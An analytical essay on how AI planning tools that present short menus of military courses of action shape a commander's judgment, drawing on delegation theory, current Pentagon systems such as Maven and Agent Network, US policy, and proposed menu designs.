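The result depends heavily on what counts as an option at the start. If only six of the 1,000 were viable, including the three on the menu, cutting the six to one takes 2.58 bits, and the commander's share rises to 61 percent even though the menu and the pick are unchanged. The share also depends on how duplicates are counted. Suppose the Swedish battalion planner shows a commander ten ways to assign ten platoons. Measured against all 289 billion possible assignments, the commander's pick supplies about 9 percent of the narrowing. Treating identical platoons as interchangeable reduces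 the total to about 21 million and raises the share to 14 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the commander is equally likely to pick any of the three plans. A commander who takes the recommended plan nine times in ten, and splits the rest evenly between the other two, supplies only 0.57 bits on average. That figure measures how predictable the commander is and doesn't show a lack of freedom, because someone who usually agrees with a good staff may have been free to overrule it every time.

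The measure shows a gap in the argument about menus, because the commander does some of the earlier narrowing. If the commander's planning guidance cuts the 1,000 options to 100 before the staff begins, that cut accounts for 3.32 bits and the pick for 1.58, together 49 percent of the total. Premise 3 could then be true, because the earlier steps settled far more than the pick, but the commander would still have done about half of the narrowing.

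### What the pick is worth

None of these measures takes account of what happens in the battle. A fourth compares two differences in value:

- the best possible plan minus the best plan on the menu, which is the value lost in writing the menu
- the best plan on the menu minus the worst, which is the value that the pick decides

Suppose the best possible plan is worth 90. Writing a menu with plans worth 70, 69 and 68 loses 20, and picking the worst of them instead of the best loses only 2 more. Writing a menu with plans worth 90, 60 and 30 loses nothing, but picking the worst instead of the best loses 60. Premise 3 is true of the first menu but false of the second.

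How much choice a menu leaves can also depend on the commander's values. In the invented example of six courses of action (COAs), one menu holds A, B and C, the three most likely to succeed. For a commander who cares only about success, limiting the menu to these three loses nothing, and 4 percentage points depend on the pick. For a commander who would give up one percentage point of success to avoid four casualties, D is the best COA. Leaving it off loses the equivalent of 9.5 points, and only about 3 depend on the pick, so for this commander writing the menu matters more than choosing from it.

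This measure fails too, because adding a hopeless option inflates it. If a plan worth 0 replaces the plan worth 68 in the first menu, the value at stake jumps from 2 to 70, although no sensible commander would consider the new plan. Comparing only the best two plans would fix this, but it would also ignore the danger of a bad plan that looks good. If the menu has plans worth 90, 89 and 10 and the third looks attractive, avoiding it may be the commander's main contribution.

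#### The plan the commander would have written

Suppose a commander has privately worked out a plan to use the upstream ford at four in the morning, with a feint at the bridge. The menu she receives includes that plan, so she can choose what she already wanted, and she does.

If a commander's favourite plan is on the menu, then by her own values she lost nothing when the menu was written. But if she had wanted to infiltrate on foot, and no such plan was on the menu, she could not have done it. She has as little discretion as a commander who dislikes all three plans, and was only luckier. If the menu held nothing but her favourite plan, the value measure would give zero for both the loss from writing the menu and her pick, as though nobody had decided anything.

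Luck affects a commander's responsibility. If the menu happens to include the attack she would have ordered without it, she can't say that the menu left her nothing better, as a commander who disliked every plan could.

The case is different if her plan appears on the menu every night, which is unlikely to be luck. The software may have learned from her earlier orders, in which case the menu would change if her wishes did. She would then have some discretion even with a menu of one, much as a general does when his deputy always knows what he wants. The number of options is a poor measure of her discretion in a relationship like that.

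#### Three plans and an indifferent commander

Suppose the three plans differ only in which village the column drives through. The roads are equally fast and safe for the troops, and the commander doesn't care which one they take. Picking a plan still narrows the options by 1.58 bits, but the choice makes no difference by the commander's values.

The villagers do care which road the column uses, because the enemy may shell it. For them, the commander's choice could matter more than everything the staff did beforehand. He has discretion over something important but doesn't recognise it as a decision, and a planning tool that scores only speed and losses would give all three roads the same score.

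### What "most of the judgment" can mean

The table applies all four measures to four invented menus. Each menu has three plans from an original 1,000, and the best possible plan is worth 90. The features and weights are the same as for the river crossing, so the highest possible diversity is 8.

| Menu and values | Number | Diversity | Pick's share of narrowing | Lost in writing the menu | Decided by the pick |
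|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge at midnight, 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. (70, 69, 68) | 3 | 4 | 16% | 20 | 2 |
| Bridge at midnight and 2 a.m., ford at noon (70, 69, 0) | 3 | 8 | 16% | 20 | 70 |
| Bridge at midnight and noon, ford at midnight (90, 60, 30) | 3 | 8 | 16% | 0 | 60 |
| The same three plans on another night (70, 70, 70) | 3 | 8 | 16% | 20 | 0 |

If judgment means rejecting options, whoever writes the menu almost always does most of it, but this proves little because most of the rejected plans may have been hopeless. If it is measured by diversity, the menu writer does most of it only when most kinds of plan disappear before the commander sees the menu. Half disappeared in the first row and none in the others. If it means narrowing the options, the menu writer does most of it whenever more than nine options deserved consideration, though people can argue indefinitely about how many did.

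Value is the measure closest to what people usually mean when they ask who decided a battle. By that measure, premise 3 holds when the plans on the menu are worth about the same and the best of them is much worse than the best possible plan, but it does not hold in general.

Software that picks the three highest-scoring plans from thousands will usually return plans with similar scores. If the score is sound, the commander has little left to decide and has lost little. If the score leaves out a ridge or a village, the best plan may be missing from the menu, and the plans on it may differ greatly despite their similar scores.

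### Delegation sets

Economists have studied menus that superiors write for subordinates. Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984) considers a superior who must rely on a better-informed subordinate with different preferences. The superior can't use payments to align their preferences, so the only control is a delegation set, the list of decisions the subordinate may take. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) classes this as institutional control, meaning control by choosing the set of permitted actions.

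*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) sets out the standard version of the delegation problem. The right decision depends on a fact that only the subordinate observes. The subordinate always wants somewhat more than the superior, and both weigh an error by its square, so an error of 2 is four times as bad as an error of 1.

Suppose a crossing needs between 0 and 10 units, with every amount equally likely, and the subordinate always wants to send 2 more than the crossing needs. The superior's best rule is to cap the number sent at 8. The subordinate then sends 2 too many when the crossing needs less than 6, and otherwise sends 8. Needs between 6 and 10 average 8, so the cap is right on average in the cases where it applies. The average squared error is about 2.9. It would be 4 with no cap, and about 8.3 if the superior ignored the subordinate and always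 sent 5.

If the subordinate wants 4 extra units, the best cap falls to 6. If the subordinate wants 5 extra units, the best cap falls to 5. The subordinate would always send 5 under that cap, so the superior may as well order 5 directly. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) summarises Holmström's general finding as saying that agents get more discretion when their preferences are closer to the superior's.

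Anesi and Seidmann show that when the unknown fact can take only a few values, the superior should remove some middle decisions as well as set a cap. Suppose the crossing needs 2 units if the enemy is weak and 6 otherwise, and the subordinate always wants to send one more than needed. With only a cap of 6, the subordinate sends 3 when the enemy is weak. If the only permitted numbers are 2 and 6, the subordinate sends 2, because 2 is closer to 3 than 6 is, and the superior gets the right number in both cases. Their example is a judge who forbids a jury to compromise on a lesser charge. To get honest use of information, a superior may therefore ban the kind of middle option that a staff may add to steer a commander.

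These rules depend on how likely the superior thinks each situation is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops these estimates and has the superior minimise the largest possible regret. The best rule is partly random and lets the subordinate either keep to a default or choose from a range of higher decisions separated from it by a gap, so a small change in the situation does not justify leaving the default. This may suit military use better than the standard model, since few armies can estimate how likely an unfamiliar enemy is to take any particular action.

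#### How a machine's menu reverses the arrangement

A planning tool works through the details and lists the options, and the superior picks from that list. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

The reversal removes much of what made the limits useful. Holmström's superior restricts the list to guard against the subordinate's bias, but biased software that writes the list passes its bias on to the commander. A subordinate ordered to send no more than eight units also knows that nine is forbidden and can argue about it, but a commander shown three plans can't tell which other plans somebody excluded for a reason and which the search never reached.

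But the reversal is only partial, because the task orders that a commander types in are a delegation set for the software. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* describes a similar arrangement, in which the superior announces in advance which proposals are acceptable and the agent chooses what to propose.

To a brigade commander's superiors, the commander is a well-informed subordinate, and a planning tool that permits only certain kinds of plan limits what that subordinate can do. The CSBA designers had something like this in mind when they stopped teams from editing plans. Seen this way, the machine's menu is an ordinary delegation set, and Holmström's model offers a standard for judging it. The limits should be loose for commanders who share the army's aims, and tight only where their aims diverge. Leaving out options because a search stopped early neither gives commanders useful freedom nor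 guards against diverging aims.

### The illusion of opting

All four measures assume that the commander already knows what they want. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, a philosophical preprint with no data, Ji (2026) questions this assumption for decisions that shape a life.

Ji starts from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions, which distinguishes three ways of entering a new future. In opting, a person confronts a transforming and often irreversible choice, aware of the life they are giving up. In converting, somebody or something pushes the person into new values. In drifting, the person gets there by inertia or a series of small steps. Ji argues that AI systems can preserve the outward signs of opting while people convert or drift. One example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable,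 while the same technology reorganises the entry-level jobs the degree was meant to lead to. Ji stresses that this illusion can arise even when people have plenty of options.

Most river crossings are not decisions of this kind, but starting a war might be. President Johnson's step-by-step path to bombing North Vietnam looks like drifting. No computer wrote his options, so drift is not unique to AI. Ji's claim that AI produces the illusion on an unprecedented scale needs evidence.

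Such evidence would be hard to collect. In Ji's account, the decision looks meaningful to an observer, and the person making it may feel no pressure, so neither is well placed to detect the illusion. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the idea alone.

The value measure has a serious weakness. If officers work for years with a tool that ranks plans by enemy dead, they may come to want high body counts. The measured loss from a menu ranked that way would then fall to zero because the commanders' values had changed. Anyone using the measure would have to record what commanders wanted before they started using the tool.

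Ji also complains that research on human oversight focuses on the professional who operates a system and neglects the people subject to the decision. Researchers could study the indifferent commander's discretion, for example, and find nothing wrong without ever considering the people in the three villages.

### Who proposes and who selects

Few published figures separate proposing an option from selecting it. One set comes from AI research. In *Atria Dawn*, Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 769 task records from 56 people who worked on their language model. They asked participants in execution roles who had proposed and who had selected the options in three kinds of decision.

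Who proposed an option varied greatly with the kind of decision, but a human usually made the final choice. In decisions about methods and parameters, AI proposed the option and a human selected it 55.4 percent of the time. Humans made the final choice in 85.5 percent of these decisions and AI in 9.2 percent. AI proposed only 16.9 percent of goals, and humans made the final choice on 93.4 percent of them.

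A human both proposed and selected the method in about 30 percent of method decisions (85.5 minus 55.4). The human share of the judgment could be as low as 30 percent or as high as 86, depending on how much credit selecting deserves. Counting only who made the final choice, as an army would if it counted signatures, would give only the higher figure.

The review relies on participants' descriptions of their own work on their own project, and people may overstate their part in a decision. The report has an appendix on its benchmark tests but none on how the survey was run. Its conclusion also gives the AI's share of proposed options as 64.6 percent, while the main text gives 55.4 percent. The higher figure seems to add in the 9.2 percent that AI selected.

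The published figures also don't show how many options the AI offered each time or how much they differed, so approving a single suggestion would look the same as choosing among five very different ones. Guo and colleagues do say that most of the AI's proposals were variations within a direction a researcher had already set. The researchers were therefore giving something like a commander's planning guidance, and the 55.4 percent probably understates their influence.

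Guo and colleagues worry that this influence will not last. The median number of actions the AI agents took for each human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5 in four weeks, so each human decision rested on more work that nobody had inspected closely. They warn that people could end up as reviewers who can only say "yes". There is no sign of that in their records yet. Participants discarded only 1 percent of the AI's main outputs, which alone might suggest rubber-stamping, but 56.5 percent were substantially revised, mostly by the AI after a person had asked for changes. A military staff under attack might not have time to request changes and wait for them, as these researchers did.

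## A commander's powers to change the menu

To avoid being limited to a bad menu, a commander needs more than time to request changes. Premise 1 of the argument about menus is that commanders can choose only what is on the menu, and premise 4 is that they will find omissions hard to detect or repair. Whether these premises are true depends on what a commander is allowed to do besides choose from the menu.

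### Seven powers

Suppose a brigade commander has 30 minutes before orders must go out. The menu lists three attacks on the bridge but leaves out the best plan, which uses the upstream ford.

The commander can reject all three plans, but that doesn't produce the ford plan. It leaves her with the reversion outcome, presumably staying on the near bank, which may not be safe.

Changing the inputs and rerunning the software takes longer. If a run takes one minute and reading three plans takes six, she can look at four menus in the half hour, including the original. That is plenty if changing some input, such as raising the acceptable risk, might produce a plan that uses the ford. But if the software's map wrongly marks the ford as impassable, she has to know about the error and correct it to get such a plan.

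To amend a plan, a commander needs an open rule, which allows changes to the options presented, and a quick way to check the result. She needs the check because moving one company changes the timing, fuel and covering fire of others. Software such as COA-GPT, which accepts changes in ordinary English, could make this fast. But amending works best when the plan she wants is close to one already on the menu. Turning a bridge attack into a ford crossing, for example, means replacing nearly all of the plan.

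A commander can change the menu most by adding her own plan, since it can be one the software would never have produced. This also takes the most work. If she needs 19 minutes to produce the plan, like the human teams in DASH 3, and has already spent seven on the software's menu, she has four left to compare the ford plan with the rest. If the software can't represent it, her plan will have no score while the others do, and a staff used to scores may take that as a bad sign.

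Commanders may lose the power to change the menu if they never practise it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a provision in the Senate's draft defence bill that would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Drafting a plan by hand would be a sensible skill to include in that assessment.

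To find out what the software discarded, the commander needs a searchable record. The Swedish battalion planner evaluates about 4,500 assignments for ten platoons, and reading them at one a minute would take 75 hours. A search for the best discarded plan that used the ford could take seconds. It would cover only the plans the software had evaluated, but she would learn from an empty result that none of them used the ford, and she could ask why.

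She could also consult a second source, such as a neighbouring headquarters or another program. If two programs each have a 20 percent chance of missing the ford plan, and their errors are independent, both miss it 4 percent of the time. If half of each program's misses have a shared cause, such as the same outdated map, both miss it about 11 percent of the time.

Finally, she can delay the decision. Nearly all her other powers take time to use, so delay gives her more opportunity to use them. It may also bring information that the menu lacked, such as a patrol's report on the depth of the ford. Waiting does little harm if the enemy is sitting still, but a great deal if the enemy is digging in.

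These powers don't help a commander who doesn't suspect that a better plan is missing. Imagine 100 decisions in which 30 menus omit a much better plan. The commander suspects an omission in 15 of those 30 cases. In 9 of the 15, she takes a step that would recover the plan, but she has time to finish in only 6. With unlimited time, she would repair all 9. If she suspected every menu but had the same time limits, she would repair 12, but she would also spend time challenging the 70 menus that didn't omit a much better plan.

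Premise 1 is therefore false wherever commanders may amend or add plans. Premise 4 can still hold there, because a commander who is allowed to add the ford plan might not think of it.

### What current US systems offer

Palantir, the software company behind the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, has demonstrated how a chatbot could supply options. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which relays a report by Wired, describes an analyst who receives an alert about unusual enemy activity and asks the chatbot which unit might be involved. The chatbot suggests an armoured battalion. The analyst can then request more surveillance, for example by a reconnaissance drone, or ask for courses of action. The chatbot lists several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a tactical ground team, which can go to a commander for approval.

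In this sequence, the analyst holds most of the powers. The analyst decides whether to look further, words the request, and could presumably reword it and ask again. The commander receives the finished list. It is unclear from NDTV's account whether the commander can edit a plan, add one or see what else the chatbot considered. The three named options differ in kind, unlike those on many menus. They don't include continuing to watch, although the analyst can arrange that separately.

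A demonstration is weak evidence of what units use. The chatbot in these demonstrations was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon later labelled Anthropic's products a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to give the government unrestricted access to its models. A different model might list different options.

Maven is in wide use. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the deputy defense secretary made it a program of record in March 2026. ExecutiveGov (2026) describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh response options and track outcomes, but "weigh" could mean anything from comparing three fixed choices to building a plan by hand. CSIS describes Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that does not plan missions, so its menus probably concern how to strike a target more than how to fight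 a campaign. That may be changing, since Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that Maven is expanding into force disposition, modelling and simulation.

The Pentagon announced a more ambitious tool, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, reports that the tool's AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and within seconds turn what they find into structured options for commanders. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the agents will also recommend courses of action. It lists the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe as the project's partners. Stanley promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

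Software that scans intelligence continuously could produce a menu before any commander asks for one. If the agents start from whatever they find in the intelligence, commanders lose the early influence that they have through task orders and planning guidance, unless the designers restore it, perhaps by letting commanders set standing priorities. It is unclear from the announcement whether commanders can set them.

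The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which it approved in April 2026 but did not publish, describes a similar change. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, quotes the doctrine as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says humans initiate actions in current practice.

Reruns may be slower in tools for larger operations. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026), writing for Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge, say that its agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test COAs. This is the vendor's plan rather than a test result. If changing one assumption meant repeating the whole set, a commander who questioned the results in the morning would have to wait until the next morning for an answer.

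The public record on Maven and Agent Network indicates only that a commander can withhold approval, the most basic power. It does not establish whether a commander can amend an option, add one or see those the software discarded, though either system may well allow all three.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention, although most new ones need approval from senior officials. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as stricter than this, saying it maintains that a human operator has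 always been in the loop.

Whether the directive applies to software that only proposes plans depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which on a plain reading leaves out a stand-alone planning tool. But it counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if the system cues potential targets to an operator or prioritises selected ones, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. A target list inside a missile battery's fire-control system would therefore fall under the directive, while the same list on a headquarters laptop probably would not.

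Even where the directive applies, an operator who picks one of three machine-chosen targets probably complies with it. The directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, and for clear procedures to switch functions on and off. It does not require that anyone be able to add an option or see the options the machine rejected.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, or by early September. It is unclear from public reporting whether the department met that deadline. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This standard is more useful for a plan that goes wrong than for one that was omitted, because an omitted plan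 has no outcome to monitor.

The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That should stop a vendor from quietly retuning a planning tool during a campaign, but it doesn't address any bias in the scoring formula the vendor originally delivered.

CSIS wants the update to cover software that selects targets and directs forces. But its proposed definition covers only agents that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude a tool that offers three plans and waits for a person to choose. Elsewhere CSIS describes the scope as any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include such a tool.

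The Senate's draft defence bill comes closer to addressing the problem. According to NOTUS, it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the planning incorporates "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve. Liang reports that covered systems would also have to keep records of their target selection data and logic. Those records could explain why a target was on the list, but they would have to cover targets left off it only if officials read "logic" broadly enough. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the draft in June 2026, but Liang considered its passage through the full Congress uncertain.

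Written guidance also has limited force. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The office surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage. But somebody would have to enforce any rule about showing commanders discarded options, and by February the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts.

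Campaigners want "meaningful human control", a stronger standard than the directive's. It would help with menus only if "meaningful" covered where the options came from.

### Designs for a better menu

One proposal is that commanders sketch a plan before they see the software's. The study of airline pilots supports this, but the Weasel experiment is weak evidence against it.

A short version might flag missing options. The commander writes a line or two, such as "ford, before dawn", and the staff checks whether the menu has anything like it. If not, someone asks why. This takes a couple of minutes, and comparing two lists is easier than noticing that something is missing. It can only catch omissions that the commander has thought of, and researchers would need to test whether commanders still ask why after the software has been right 20 times in a row.

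Building a diverse menu deals with some of the others. In the invented example of six COAs, the staff could offer A, D and E instead of the three most likely to succeed, A, B and C. A commander who cares only about success loses nothing, because A is still there. If time is ignored, A, D and E also include the best plan for any commander who would give up at most one percentage point of the chance of success to avoid each casualty. A, B and C include it only for commanders who would give up at most an eighth of a point.

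A diverse menu makes a careless commander's choice riskier, since D and E are much less likely to succeed than B and C. The Swedish planner shows that grouping similar plans is technically feasible, but its developers tested the search, not whether commanders chose better from the grouped plans.

A log of discarded options must be short to help a commander before the battle as well as an inquiry afterwards. The software could add one line beneath the menu showing the best plan it rejected and the limit that plan broke. If the staff had screened out every COA with more than 50 losses, the line would show COA A, with its 80 percent chance of success and 120 losses. The commander would then know about the limit and could overrule it. The line couldn't show a plan that the search never generated.

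Shuffling the order of the plans is even easier, but it doesn't restore plans the software left out, and it discards useful information if the software ranks plans well. Its best use may be as a test. If commanders choose the first of three shuffled plans in 50 cases out of 100, when chance would give about 33, the army has learned that position is affecting their decisions.

A second generator is becoming easier to arrange. NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors, and according to ExecutiveGov the Pentagon's central AI portal now offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. But access to general-purpose models still falls short of having two working planning tools, and different language models tend to give similar answers to the same request. An army would probably get more variety by pairing a language model with a program that searches simulated battles,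 or by giving the second generator a different job, such as finding the best plan that avoids the bridge.

### Speed and habitual plans

The main objection to letting commanders change the menu is that it defeats the software's purpose. Commanders would lose time, and the new targeting doctrine warns that future warfare may be fast enough to require completely autonomous systems. They would also drift back to the familiar plans that an enemy expects, which is why the designers of the CSBA wargames banned home-made plans.

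The objection is right for some tasks. A crew with ten seconds to intercept a missile can't discuss which options the software discarded, and should settle such questions in training.

A river crossing at dawn is different, because the software saves time that the commander can use to exercise her powers. In DASH 3 the tools were at least 18 minutes faster than the human teams. If the commander gets nine of those minutes, she can do one seven-minute rerun and still send the order nine minutes earlier than a human staff would have. Her superiors decide whether she gets any of that time. Agent Network's stated aim is to shorten the time between intelligence and decision, and if the army uses the whole saving to issue orders sooner, her right to rerun the software will be of little use.

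The risk that commanders will edit plans out of habit is harder to dismiss. Players in the CSBA games were uncomfortable with unusual plans, and some would surely have edited them into usual ones. The harm depends on how often edits do that and how much worse they make the plan. Suppose an edit that repairs a real omission improves a plan by 20 points and one that only restores a habit makes it worse by 5. Editing then improves plans on average if more than one edit in five is a real repair. An army could estimate the true proportion in exercises by saving the software's version of each plan alongside the commander's and playing both against a live opponent. A simulator would be a poor substitute for the opponent, since it might share the software's blind spots.

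In the meantime, an army could let commanders add plans to the menu but not remove any. Familiar plans would then have to beat the unusual ones, and commanders' changes could not lower the best score on the menu. Commanders may still favour their own plans, which would make the force more predictable to an enemy who has studied its doctrine. But an enemy with a copy of the software would find the unedited plans easier to predict than the commanders' own.
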